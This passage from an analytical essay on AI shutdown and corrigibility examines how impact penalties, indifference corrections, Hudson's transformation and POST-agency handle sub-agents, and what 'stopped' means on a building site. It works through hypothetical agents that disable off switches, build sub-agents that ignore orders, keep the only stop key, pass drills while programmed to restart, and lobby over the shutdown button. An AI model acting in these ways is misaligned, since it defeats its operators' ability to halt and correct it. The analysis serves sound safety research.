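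Turner and colleagues prefer a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Under this baseline, the robot no longer gains by throwing the vase away, and doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

The stepwise baseline misses some delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is one point for each step the agent is running, and the agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, it could collect 10 points by disabling the switch now, or 9 by doing nothing now and disabling it a step later. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 10. In the tests, the version of the agent that looked only one step ahead disabled its switch.

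To correct this, the agent can use inaction rollouts. It simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, and compares the result with doing nothing throughout. The agent is still running at the end of one rollout but has shut down by the end of the other, so the penalty is large.

The choice of baseline matters again once people have ordered a stop. Suppose an engine line is running and the penalty counts engines. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the line adds ten engines a step, so the agent improves its score by halting it. A stepwise baseline with rollouts instead compares halting the line with doing nothing from now on. Halting it then removes ten future engines a step, so the agent would lose points for halting its own sub-agent and none for leaving it alone. $R_S$ would have to outweigh that loss.

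### How a sub-agent escapes the count

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong shows how a sub-agent can defeat attainable utility preservation. His example is a grid with a blue button and a red button. The agent earns 1 point, discounted by the time taken, when any robot first reaches the blue button. The only auxiliary reward is 1 point, earned when any robot first reaches the red button.

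The agent starts eight moves from the red button. With a discount factor of 0.9, chosen here to make the example concrete, the most it could achieve under the auxiliary reward is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

Armstrong uses the inaction baseline at this stage. Nothing in the grid changes unless the agent acts, so the baseline stays at 0.43. At first, he penalises only increases in what the agent could achieve.

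A short corridor to the blue button passes beside the red one. At the corridor's closest point, the agent would be one move from the red button and could achieve 0.90, so the penalty there is 0.47 times the weight. If the weight is large, the agent takes a winding 28-move corridor that stays at least eight moves from the red button.

But it can also assemble a sub-agent from nearby parts. Suppose this takes five moves, and either robot can then walk the short corridor in nine.

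| Plan | Moves until a robot presses blue | Reward | Highest penalty in any step, before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the winding corridor | 28 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Agent takes the short corridor | 9 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Sub-agent takes the short corridor | 14 | 0.23 | 0 |

The sub-agent passes within one move of the red button without causing a penalty, because the penalty depends only on what would happen if the agent itself started pursuing the button. The agent is still eight moves away, and the sub-agent isn't programmed to change course to help it.

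This works only if the agent gives up control. If the agent could order the sub-agent to go south and be obeyed, it could have the red button pressed in one move, and the full 0.47 would count. The penalty therefore gives the agent an incentive to build a machine that ignores its orders, which is alarming in a measure meant to make sub-agents safe.

If the measure also penalises lost ability, the agent needs a sub-agent that obeys it to exactly the right degree. Armstrong imagines an agent that gives its only pair of legs to the sub-agent. The sub-agent must then stay near enough to reach the red button on command, but always take eight moves to do so.

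The inaction baseline still restricts the sub-agent somewhat. If the sub-agent headed for the red button, the agent could wait for it to arrive, which would raise the agent's attainable score and therefore the penalty. This stops the sub-agent from pressing the button but not from gaining the power to press it. In *Appendix*, an earlier post with a similar grid, certain squares give a robot the permanent ability to teleport, and a robot can reach the red button only by teleporting. The penalty keeps the agent two moves away from those squares, but the sub-agent walks onto one and teleports to the blue button.

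Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, even the ban on pressing the red button disappears. The agent programs the sub-agent to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction. Activating the sub-agent doesn't change the agent's own quickest route to the red button, so there is no penalty. From then on the agent does nothing, which is also the baseline action, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the sub-agent does.

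So calculating $Q_i$ still requires the definition that penalising influence was supposed to make unnecessary. To work out what "the agent" could achieve, designers must decide which choices belong to the agent and which belong to the rest of the world. Armstrong would like to count the sub-agent's abilities too, but then someone would have to identify the sub-agent in advance and say what else it could have done. The sub-agent might be just a boulder that the agent has set rolling past the red button, and neither a boulder nor an engine line on a timer has alternative plans to count.

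According to Armstrong, the underlying fault is that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its future choices, even without a second machine. For example, if the agent first disables its ability to turn while walking, it can go straight past the red button, because it could no longer turn to press the button.

Armstrong worked these cases out by hand on small grids with one auxiliary reward. *Conservative Agency* uses 30 by default, so the sub-agent would have to keep 30 attainable scores close to their baselines. He argues that a capable sub-agent could do this, and that its penalty would only have to be lower than that of other ways of doing the task, not zero. That is plausible for a very capable agent but much less so for a weak one.

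### Repairs and what they assume

Armstrong's own analysis suggests dropping the reference to the agent from the penalty. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) considers a measure that compares the expected values of a very large number of variables with their values in a world where the agent never acted. An extra engine counts no matter who built it, so building a sub-agent doesn't help the agent avoid the penalty. This is the soundest repair against sub-agents, and it is close to the idea Armstrong described in 2015. But designers must list variables that cover whatever a sub-agent might do, and estimate, perhaps years later, how the world would have gone without the agent. The inaction baseline also brings back the vase problem, and a sub-agent can still gain power as long as it doesn't use that power to change the listed variables.

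A commenter under that post suggests keeping attainable utility preservation but choosing auxiliary rewards that a sub-agent is certain to earn. One such reward is given when the world reaches any state other than the one before the sub-agent existed. In an inaction rollout without a sub-agent, the agent earns nothing because nothing changes. A sub-agent would soon change something, and the resulting difference in reward counts as a penalty.

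Armstrong objects that choosing such rewards requires a definition of a sub-agent. The commenter replies that designers need only recognise the starting state. That seems right for a motionless grid, but in a working factory the state changes every second whatever the agent does, so doing nothing would earn the reward too. Designers would need a reward that every sub-agent triggers but ordinary events don't, which is hard to write without knowing what a sub-agent is.

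The two also disagree about how much the penalty would achieve. Armstrong points out that a sub-agent can control its effects very precisely, so building one may incur a smaller penalty than almost any other useful plan. The commenter agrees that the comparison matters and adds a case where the influence penalty itself gives the agent a reason to build a sub-agent. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, so a stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises the driver for every turn of the wheel. An agent that hands the driving to a sub-agent and then does nothing avoids those repeated penalties.

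Another reader of the illustrated post suggests deleting the comparison with doing nothing and penalising the whole of $Q_i(s,a)$, but immediately rejects the idea because the agent would then have a reason to stop anyone nearby from becoming too good at the auxiliary goal. The formula doesn't distinguish people from sub-agents. The reader expects that a robust measure will need some rules about responsibility, as when parents answer for a young child who breaks a vase. Turner disagrees and calls responsibility a "red herring" in measuring impact. He argues that simple measures already work in complex environments and that the deleted comparison may be a decent idea when the agent can observe only part of the world.

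In a comment under *Appendix*, Turner calls the sub-agent problem the primary remaining challenge in impact measurement and promises partial solutions. One is to make the agent's own reward function the only auxiliary reward. Agents usually gain power to score higher, so it should be hard for an agent to gain useful power without raising the score it could attain.

Armstrong found a way round this too. The agent programs the sub-agent to hold the agent back for one turn if construction finishes on time, but not if it finishes a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then lead to the same attainable score, so the agent gets no penalty for building. Once the sub-agent exists, the agent does nothing for ever, as before.

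A measure could also depend on people's abilities instead of the agent's. *Be Considerate* describes a proposal to reward the agent according to an estimate of a human's empowerment, roughly their control over future states. An engine line that nobody can stop would reduce that control, whoever built it. The proposal assumes that the agent can estimate people's control accurately. The designers must also decide whose control matters, since a stop button may increase an operator's control while reducing a customer's.

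*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the comparison with a cautious default but replaces the agent's own attainable scores with scores from outside overseers, such as smaller models. These overseers would have to detect a sub-agent before they could penalise its creation.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends attainable utility preservation to agents that are uncertain about the state of the world. One possible auxiliary value is 1 if the agent's off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. The paper says its impact signals work on conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but that agents working for hours with tools will need richer training data.

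The paper's proof relies on inheritance, not the impact penalty, to control sub-agents. The agent creates them through an explicit "spawn" action, and each new process inherits all five parts of the agent's objective. If the agent instead pays a contractor to build an engine line, it never uses that action, so the line inherits nothing.

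## The case for sub-agents that inherit shutdown without a clause

An agent that pays a contractor to build an engine line passes none of its objectives on to the line, but it may still want to be able to stop the line. Holtman expects most capable agents to want this. When the world is hard to predict, an agent doesn't know which sub-goals it will pursue later, so it benefits from sub-agents it can halt and redirect, even if the controls take extra resources. If he is right, the agent will install stop functions for its own purposes, and no penalty for leaving them out is needed.

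Holtman's claim that his agent meets all five conditions from 2015 depends on his assumption that the incentive to keep control will be enough to meet the fourth, on sub-agents.

### When control is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent will want to change what a sub-agent does, $V$ the number of points it would gain by making the change, and $c$ the cost of the controls. The agent pays for the controls when

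$$p \times V > c$$

Suppose installing controls on an engine line lowers the agent's score by 1 point. The controls let the agent switch the line to gearboxes, which would gain 50 points if demand changed. If the chance of that change is 10%, the controls are worth 5 points and the agent installs them. If it is 1%, they are worth half a point and the agent leaves them out. They are worth nothing if the line will make the same engine for as long as the factory exists.

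For an agent with Holtman's correction $f_c$, $p$ leaves out the most important change of plan, the one that follows a press of the button. This agent plans roughly as if nobody will ever press the button, so it sees no value in being able to stop the line after a press. Only other surprises, such as a new competitor or a steel shortage, count toward $p$. Holtman's simulations can't show whether such surprises are common enough, because his simulated agent predicts its world perfectly. That agent was indifferent between a stoppable and an unstoppable line at the same price, as expected when $p$ is zero.

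Installing a control can also lose the agent more than it gains. If an agent scatters a thousand small sensors and would gain a tenth of a point by redirecting each one, it isn't worth giving up a point to put a receiver on a sensor, even when a change of plan is certain. Sometimes the agent would do better with no control at all. For example, a customer who depends on regular deliveries might pay more for engines from a production line that the agent can't divert to other work.

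The biggest gap is that the agent has an incentive to keep control for itself. A competitor could use a stop function that is open to anyone, so the agent has a reason to encrypt the signal and keep the only key. The factory's owners could then stop the line only through the agent, which may not use the key when they want it to. After the shutdown button is pressed, $R_S$ counts cars and ignores engines, so the agent gains nothing by halting the engine line unless the line is using steel or power that could go into electric cars.

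### Who sends the stop signal

In Holtman's simulation, the main agent sends the stop signal to the second assembly line, which halts one step later. This works because the main agent keeps running after someone presses the stop button, to build electric cars. If an ordinary off switch cut the agent's power and only the agent could signal the line, the line would never get the signal.

The agent could send the signal just before it powers down. The operators would have to let it run a little longer, which is awkward if they are stopping it because they no longer trust it. The signal also has to travel through any sub-agents that have sub-agents of their own. If each agent passes it on 99% of the time, it reaches the tenth sub-agent in a chain only about 90% of the time.

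A safer design treats the absence of a signal as an order to stop, as Holtman does for the main agent's own button. Everything the agent builds could likewise run only while it keeps receiving signed permission. If a link broke, the machines beyond it would then stop instead of continuing to run.

If the main agent signs the permission, the engine line stops soon after the agent does, but the operators can't stop the line without stopping the agent too. An agent could also leave a small program elsewhere that keeps signing after the agent shuts down. If each machine in a chain of five waits three steps before it treats silence as an order to stop, the delays add up, and the last machine may run for another 15 steps. If the operators instead broadcast permission to every machine from one centre, the wait is three steps however long the chain is. But a fault at the centre then halts the whole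 factory, including any equipment that isn't safe to halt.

A broadcast can stop machines without anyone knowing who built them, but only if they have a receiver and need the permission to run. So far, the agent has been free to build machines without a receiver.

### Making the stoppable part the cheap one

Holtman proposes keeping components with stop functions cheaper than those without. The agent would then build stoppable sub-agents to save resources.

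Suppose a plain controller costs 10 points and one with a stop function costs 11. A tax of 2 points on the plain controller makes the stoppable one cheaper. An agent with $f_c$ then buys the stoppable one, and has no reason to remove the stop function afterwards if removing it takes any effort. But an agent that expects to earn 200 points from a petrol line after the press would pay the tax. So something like $f_c$ must first remove the motive to earn points after the press, and the tax can then offset the small difference in cost.

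The agent also has to keep buying controllers instead of making its own. If it can set up a workshop for 300 points and make plain controllers for 8 points each instead of buying them for 11, it recovers the 300 points after 100 controllers. A large factory might need far more than that. Software is harder still because an agent can copy a program for almost nothing, but the program needs a computer to run on, so the stop function would have to be in the computer.

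This approach doesn't require tracing a machine to its maker, since the prices are the same for every buyer. A regulator has to decide which components need a stop function, when the same motor can drive a fan or a robot arm and the same server can run payroll or a sub-agent. The regulator must also specify whose signal the component obeys, or the agent will buy a compliant controller and keep the key to its stop function.

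### Hudson's transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, changes the agent's goal instead of its surroundings. It converts an ordinary goal into one that accepts updates, and treats shutdown as an update that gives the agent the goal of stopping immediately.

Suppose the factory's agent expects to score 100 points under its present goal if it keeps that goal, and 30 if its operators carry out a planned update. It can disable the update button, but would lose 2 points for doing so and end up with 98.

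The first step is to make the agent short-sighted. Its reward for an action becomes $Q$, the total it would expect under the original goal if it took that action and chose optimally from then on. The agent maximizes only the reward for its current action, but that reward already includes the rewards expected later. The same actions therefore remain best, so the agent would still give up 2 points to disable the button.

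Next, the designers let the agent reject updates without losing points. Each action $a$ now comes in two versions, $a_0$, which rejects any update, and $a_1$, which accepts it. The agent no longer has a reason to give up 2 points to disable the button, because rejecting the update achieves the same thing.

Finally, the designers calculate the reward as if the agent had rejected the update, whichever version it chose, and add a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

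$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } i = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } i = 0 \end{cases}$$

With $\delta$ at 1, the four options compare as follows.

| Option | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Make cars, reject the update | 100 | 100 |
| Disable the button, reject updates | 98 | 98 |
| Disable the button, accept updates | 98 | 99 |
| Make cars, accept the update | 30 | 101 |

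The option that was worst under the original goal is now the best. Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until the first update signal. The proof covers goals that don't include their own preservation as an end in itself. The performance result also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whatever the agent's goal is. Disabling the button must also have some downside for the agent, because otherwise the third option would tie with the fourth.

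Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross tiles that might shut it down, some through a proper signal and some through an improper one. It could disable either kind but was supposed to disable only the improper ones. Transformed agents usually did so, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did. In the second, an agent collected ripe and unripe fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update to collect only ripe fruit. The transformed agent stayed closest to the intended behaviour. A large reward for being updated worked nearly as well, but the agent often walked past ripe fruit to get itself updated. Both experiments had a single agent that couldn't build others.

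The basic transformation doesn't protect sub-agents. $Q(s, a_0)$ describes a future without updates, where a stop receiver has no use, so the agent leaves the receiver out to save the point, just as it does under the indifference correction. Hudson argues that a corrigible agent might create an incorrigible one because corrigible agents may take more resources to make and may be less useful to their maker, since people can change the agents' goals.

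To remove the second reason, Hudson gives the agent the power to reject updates to everything that descends from it. People can then update a machine only if the machine and all its predecessors accept. Since the agent could always reject an update, a stoppable petrol line is worth as much to it as an unstoppable one, apart from the cost of making the line stoppable. For that remaining cost, Hudson subtracts a penalty:

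$$R_P(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \begin{cases} \delta_P & \text{if } a \in A_{NRC} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$A_{NRC}$ is the set of actions that create agents that aren't recursively corrigible, meaning that they or their descendants would resist correction. The penalty $\delta_P$ is larger than anything the agent could gain by choosing one of these actions over another. The designers then put this penalised goal through the same steps as before, so that the agent values its actions as if it could reject all updates but is rewarded for accepting them.

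So this design does contain a penalty clause, and its test for sub-agents depends on which actions are in $A_{NRC}$. Hudson treats the set as known but acknowledges that, in practice, someone must define when an agent has created another and which actions created it. This is hard even for an engine line. The agent orders steel, writes a controller, bolts the machinery down and switches it on. If only switching it on is in the set, the agent can avoid the penalty by hiring someone else to press the start button.

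According to a footnote in the paper, the more performance the agent loses by staying out of $A_{NRC}$, the stronger its incentive to avoid the set "on a technicality". Critics make the same point about loopholes in ordinary clauses. Like $f_c$, the power to reject updates removes most of what the agent would lose by making a petrol line stoppable, so fewer loopholes are worth using.

That power may be hard to build, as Hudson admits. It also complicates the stop signal. If the operators shut down the main agent first, it can no longer accept updates on behalf of the engine line. Someone has to decide in advance that a predecessor that doesn't respond counts as having accepted, or else shutting down the main agent will make the line impossible to correct.

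### Corrigible progeny

Aran Nayebi's workshop paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, calls the fourth condition "corrigible progeny". The condition is recursive. Every sub-agent that the agent spawns must shut down on request, leave the switch alone, and spawn only sub-agents that do the same. For this, the design relies on each spawned process inheriting its parent's five objectives.

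The paper's multi-step theorem bounds the probability of failure over many rounds for agents that have learned these objectives imperfectly. It counts only failures by the main agent: acting without approval, switching itself off unprompted, lying, or taking an irreversible step. It doesn't count a spawned process ignoring a stop order, and assumes that such processes inherit shutdown.

It also says very little about agents that plan ahead. After $T$ rounds, the bound is

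$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon\, C_\Delta \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma} + \dots + \frac{1}{\gamma^{T-1}}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ combines the errors in learning and planning, and $C_\Delta$ is smaller when the safety objectives outweigh the task by wider margins. The theorem assumes that every one of these margins is greater than $2B\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B$ is the sum of the four safety weights plus the most the task can contribute. The margin for low impact can't exceed the smallest of the four safety weights, so it must be less than $B/4$. The assumption can therefore hold only if

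$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} < \frac{1}{8}, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma < \frac{1}{9}$$

An agent with a discount factor that low hardly cares about anything beyond its next step. The agent in Holtman's factory, with a discount factor of 0.9, is far outside the theorem's range. Even within the range, the bound grows quickly unless the agent makes no errors. With $\gamma$ at 0.1 and $\varepsilon C_\Delta$ at one in a million, the bound is about 11% after six rounds and more than 100% after seven, so it no longer rules anything out.

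The test for "created by this agent" relies on the label on the spawn action, so it misses the contractor's engine line. Nayebi's agent has a second safeguard, since its highest-ranked objective makes it wait for a person's approval before it acts. The operator could refuse the contract or insist on a stop function, but this leaves the operator to notice that a purchase order will result in a sub-agent.

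Inspecting machines after the agent has built them can't fully replace inheritance. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the corrigibility conditions. An inspector can still clear a particular machine that is simple enough to understand. Nayebi also argues that a check over a limited number of steps is feasible, but a program that waits until after the limit to violate the conditions would pass it.

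### Agents with no preference about when they stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a complete course of events, and its length is the time until someone presses the shutdown button. Among trajectories where the press comes at step 6, the factory's agent would prefer making 60 cars to making 50. But it would have no preference between either of these and making 200 cars before a press at step 20.

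This is different from indifference. Thornley explains in his earlier paper that an indifferent agent starts to prefer one option as soon as that option gets slightly better, while an agent with what he calls a preferential gap may go on lacking a preference. Raising the 200 cars to 210 would therefore not give the factory's agent a reason to delay the press.

Designers can train this by running the agent through the same task several times, erasing its memory between runs, and reducing its reward each time it repeats a length. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose between lengths at random.

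Thornley proves that this pattern of preferences, together with other conditions, implies a stronger property called Neutrality+. Hudson describes the proposal as having agents decide as though they cannot affect how long they will keep acting. Such an agent would see disabling the button as a waste of resources.

Hudson objects that very unlikely events can then dominate the agent's choices. Suppose the operators will almost certainly stop the factory at step 6, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that it runs to step 25. An agent that weights the two lengths equally would give up 10 points now for an investment that yields 30 points at step 25, because half of 30 is more than 10, even though the expected return is only 0.00003 points. Thorstad argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have greatly reduced agents' performance.

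Thornley notes that his notion of a shutdownable agent is narrower than corrigibility, which also covers the new sub-agents an agent creates, so his proposal's basic guarantee doesn't include them. The proposal might still help keep sub-agents stoppable. A stoppable sub-agent and an unstoppable one behave differently only once people want everything to stop, and by then the main agent will soon be off. If training can also make the main agent ignore whatever happens after its own shutdown, it has little reason to prefer an unstoppable sub-agent.

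But the agent also has little reason to prefer a stoppable sub-agent, so a difference of a few points can decide which it chooses. Suppose a second petrol line earns 20 points per step, starting with the first, and a stop receiver subtracts 1 point. Without discounting, the line is worth the following to the agent:

| When the main agent stops | Line without a receiver | Line with a receiver |
|---|---|---|
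| After step 3 | 60 | 59 |
| After step 6 | 120 | 119 |

No matter when the shutdown button is pressed, the agent does better without the receiver, so it leaves the receiver out. Soares and colleagues found the same weakness in the indifference correction. If the training fails and the agent still values cars made after its shutdown, the line without a receiver is worth 500 points over the factory's 25 steps, which gives the agent a strong reason to build it.

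Designers could train the agent to value making only stoppable sub-agents, and a modest preference for doing so would outweigh a 1-point saving. This may be easier than training an ordinary maximiser to do the same, since the maximiser has much more to gain by just appearing to have learned the preference. The test for what counts as a sub-agent would then be applied during training. Whoever gives the rewards has to recognise when the agent has created a sub-agent, and the agent has to generalise from those examples to machines it did not see in training.

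There are some practical reasons for optimism. An AI agent that needs help can copy itself, and the copy will have the same preferences. To get a helper with different preferences, it would probably have to train one, which people are more likely to notice and which gives the agent an alignment problem of its own. The agent also won't spend resources on hiding a sub-agent just to postpone its own shutdown. But it might hide one to avoid losing points. If the operators would dismantle the second petrol line and leave the main agent running, the agent would lose 20 points a step without any change in the length of its trajectory. The copying argument also applies only to helpers as sophisticated as the agent, and a simple controller is enough to run an engine line.

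### Keeping the next goal possible

Armstrong's doubt that anyone can define a sub-agent also applies to attempts to make successors corrigible. Suppose the factory's agent has a budget for parts. It could sign a contract that commits the whole budget to petrol engines, or one that allows a later switch to batteries. It could instead hand the budget to a purchasing program that buys only petrol engines, or to one that people can redirect. The petrol-only program has the same consequences as the petrol-only contract, so if the agent avoids the program because it is an incorrigible sub-agent and then signs the contract, the operators are no better off.

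In most simple models, one can replace any set of options with a choice of sub-agents, and vice versa. A rule that covers only successors therefore misses the cases where the agent limits its own later choices directly. Operators need the agent to keep those choices open, whether or not a second agent is involved.

But a general preference for keeping options open isn't enough. Suppose the operators will almost certainly change the goal from petrol cars to electric ones, and the agent can gain one extra point by ruining the world's supply of batteries. The table gives the best score available afterwards under each goal.

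| What the agent does now | Best score if the goal stays petrol | Best score if the goal becomes electric |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both options open | 100 | 100 |
| Commits to petrol | 100 | 0 |
| Commits to petrol and ruins the battery supply | 101 | −10,000 |
| Ruins the battery supply but stays able to switch | 101 | −9,000 |

An agent that values only petrol cars will ruin the battery supply. Adding a preference for flexibility may only move it from the third row to the fourth, where it can still switch goals but has almost nothing left to switch to. To choose the first row, it has to care about electric cars before anyone asks it to. It doesn't have to care much. If it gives the electric goal a weight $w$ and the petrol goal the rest, the fourth row is worth

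$$101(1 - w) - 9{,}000\,w = 101 - 9{,}101\,w$$

which is less than 100 once $w$ is above about one in 9,100.

But the operators might choose some other goal, and the same argument applies to each one. The agent must give some weight to every goal it might later receive, or an extra option can make the expected outcome worse. The argument is only partly formal, and it isn't clear how far it extends beyond simple models, but it explains why so many designs fail on sub-agents. An agent that is purely indifferent to the later goal gives it no weight beforehand.

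Giving $R_S$ weight in planning can also give the agent a motive to lobby over the button. In Holtman's simulation, an agent began to lobby when its planning included a tenth of $R_S$. Causal indifference includes $R_S$ without creating that motive, but has the other problems that come with imagining the press as an outside event.

With this approach, the agent doesn't need a test for what it has created. It avoids building an unstoppable petrol line because the line would score badly under a goal it already cares about slightly. The approach still does not cover the engine line, because an $R_S$ that counts only cars gives the same score whether or not engine production continues, so giving that score a small weight makes no difference. The later goal has to account for any machine that is still running, whoever built it, so its designers must define what it means for the factory to have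 stopped.

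## What "stopped" could mean

Stopping is easy to define for a program on one isolated computer. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has hardly interacted with the outside world. It saves its state to disk and turns off the power. This ends everything it was doing and hurts nobody. They also ask what the same agent should do if it has started constructing a building, and no answer is obviously right.

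A penalty clause's definition of "stopped" has to satisfy two requirements that conflict on a building site. Meeting the definition must not cause anyone harm, and it must also mean that the agent's work doesn't carry on without the agent.

### The half-built building

Suppose the operators press the button one afternoon. An excavator is digging, and a hoist is carrying two workers to the fifth floor. A pump is keeping groundwater out of the foundation pit, and drums of solvent stand beside it. On a rented server, a purchasing program orders steel every morning. The agent wrote the purchasing program and the software that runs the machines.

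The agent could immediately stop controlling the machinery, but Soares and colleagues point out that this might endanger people nearby. The risk to the workers in the hoist depends on what the hoist does when it stops receiving commands.

The agent could instead dismantle everything it has started, but parts of the agent would have to stay active for hours or days. Operators who pressed the shutdown button because they no longer trusted the agent would have to let it run demolition machinery. A half-demolished building may also be less safe than a half-built one.

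Soares and colleagues think any policy requiring the agent to dispose of dangerous materials is vulnerable to "perverse instantiation", Nick Bostrom's term for an outcome that satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. If the agent loses points for every full drum of solvent on the site, it may do best by emptying the drums into the pit and letting the pump carry the solvent away.

Leaving the building as it stands avoids both demolition and disposal. The agent brings its machines to rest, and people decide what to do next. But the pump has to keep running, or the pit will flood and may undermine the house next door. The definition must therefore permit some activity, and it must distinguish the pump from the purchasing program, even though both run unattended and continue something the agent started.

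Designers could let a process continue only if halting it would endanger somebody, and only until people have removed the danger. This rule keeps the pump running and ends the steel orders, but it also gives the agent a new way to avoid fitting a stop function. Suppose the agent would lose 1 point by fitting a stop receiver to the excavator. It could instead lose half a point by driving the pump from the excavator's engine. Halting the engine would then flood the pit, so the engine would be exempt. Designers could require each safety function to have its own equipment, but somebody would have to inspect the site to enforce that.

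### Stopped, stoppable and stopped for good

An excavator that has run out of fuel has stopped, but it may not respond to any order once somebody refuels it. Another excavator may still be digging but be stoppable, because it halts as soon as the operators tell it to. As with the engine line, a clause needs to check that the agent is stoppable before the button press and that it has halted afterwards.

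It also matters how long the halt lasts. Let $\mathrm{Stopped}(z,t)$ mean that machine $z$ does nothing at time $t$ except its permitted safety functions. Then

$$\mathrm{Lasting}(z,t) \iff \mathrm{Stopped}(z,u) \text{ for every } u \ge t \text{ until the operators lift the order}$$

$$\mathrm{Stoppable}_d(z,t) \iff \text{a stop order at } t \text{ would make } \mathrm{Lasting}(z,\,t+d) \text{ true}$$

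where $d$ is the time that the machine has to comply. An engine line that halts for one step and then restarts satisfies $\mathrm{Stopped}$ for that step but never satisfies $\mathrm{Lasting}$, so it isn't stoppable. The same test excludes a machine that has a timer set to restart it while the order is in force.

Each kind of machine needs its own value of $d$. Suppose the excavator needs 5 seconds to lower its bucket and the hoist needs 40 seconds to reach a floor. If $d$ is 10 seconds for every machine, the hoist counts as unstoppable unless it brakes at once and leaves the workers between floors. An agent that loses points for unstoppable machines will then fit a brake that does this. If $d$ is a minute, both machines can stop safely, but the excavator may dig for another 55 seconds before lowering its bucket. If $d$ is a week, to leave time for dismantling, the clause permits almost anything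 during that week.

Whether a machine is stoppable depends on what would happen if somebody gave the order, so inspectors can't simply look. They can hold drills. If a machine obeys in 300 drills out of 300, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time, because a machine with a 1% failure rate would pass them all with a probability of only

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 drills, or 500 hours of lost work if each drill halts the site for ten minutes. The calculation is valid only if the machine behaves the same way in a real stop as in a drill, and a machine programmed to restart after an hour would pass every ten-minute drill.

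The definition also has to specify who may order a stop and who may lift it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Someone with no authority over the agent could therefore stop it. If the stranger could also have restarted it, he could have undone a halt ordered by the owner.

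### Stops in engineering and law

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. In category 0, the machine stops because its power is cut immediately. In category 1, the machine comes to a controlled stop and then loses power. In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

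Lawmakers have used broader terms. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as ending the model's training and the operation of the model and all its derivatives under the developer's control.

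The table applies these definitions to the building site. It also includes the simplest definition from 2015, which is a list of the agent's final actions that count as shutdown. Its entries are based on the assumption that the machinery categories apply to every machine on the site and that the list contains only "save to disk and power off".

| Definition | Excavator | Hoist with two workers | Groundwater pump | Steel orders |
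|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed final action | Keeps digging | Finishes its trip | Keeps running | Continue |
| Category 0 | Halts at once | Halts between floors | Halts; the pit floods | Continue |
| Category 1 | Lowers its bucket, then loses power | Reaches a floor, then loses power | Halts; the pit floods | Continue |
| Category 2 | Lowers its bucket, keeps power | Reaches a floor, keeps power | Halts; the pit floods unless it restarts | Continue |
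| Halt in a safe state | Halts | Reaches a floor | Presumably keeps running | Unclear |
| Full shutdown | Keeps digging | Finishes its trip | Keeps running | Continue |

The list of final actions is the easiest definition to check, but on the building site it would stop only the agent. SB 1047's definition would also stop only the agent, because the control programs are new software, not copies or modified versions of the model, and so aren't derivatives. If the agent had run the machinery through copies of itself, a full shutdown would have reached those copies, including the one controlling the hoist. The bill told developers to take account of possible disruption to critical infrastructure, but it didn't define a safe way to halt a machine.

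The machinery categories are more specific about how to stop, and engineers can choose a different one for each machine, or may need two for the same machine. Perez describes escalators in Washington that slow gently to a halt within 60 inches in ordinary use but stop immediately in an emergency, which can injure riders. On the building site, designers could use category 1 for the excavator and the hoist and leave the pump off the emergency circuit. Category 2 is a poor choice for a machine run by a sub-agent, because the sub-agent could start the machine again. The purchasing program isn't a machine, so no category covers it, and a limit on physical activity within the agent's property wouldn't cover it either.

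"In a safe state" fits the hoist and the pump best, but only because the reader fills in what is safe for each. The chemical industry uses a similar phrase, but there someone has specified the safe state for each plant, and it differs from plant to plant. Operators analyse a plant's hazards beforehand, and engineers build an automatic shutdown system that moves its valves in a fixed order when a measurement crosses a threshold. The system is often designed so that losing power or a signal also drives the plant towards its safe state.

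A clause could borrow this method by requiring a shutdown plan for each job before work begins. Under the building plan, the pump would keep running and the steel orders would end. The agent would know the site best, but if it wrote the plan, it could list machines that don't need to keep running, so people would have to review each plan. The equipment that carries out the plan also needs protection. According to Perez, investigators in 2017 found malware that could reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

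Even a perfect halt doesn't undo damage the agent has already done. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity away from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent ends the diversion, but the plants need days to recover. A definition of "stopped" can't cover that recovery, so either the reward function in force after the press would need a separate term for repairs, or people would have to make the repairs themselves.

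### How precisely people apply the word

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks that govern AI, and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of these concern the running system: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on "intelligent informatization" and Vietnam's AI law. The other four require actions such as suspending a service or revoking a licence. An order to withdraw the building agent from the market might end its maker's sales without stopping the excavator.

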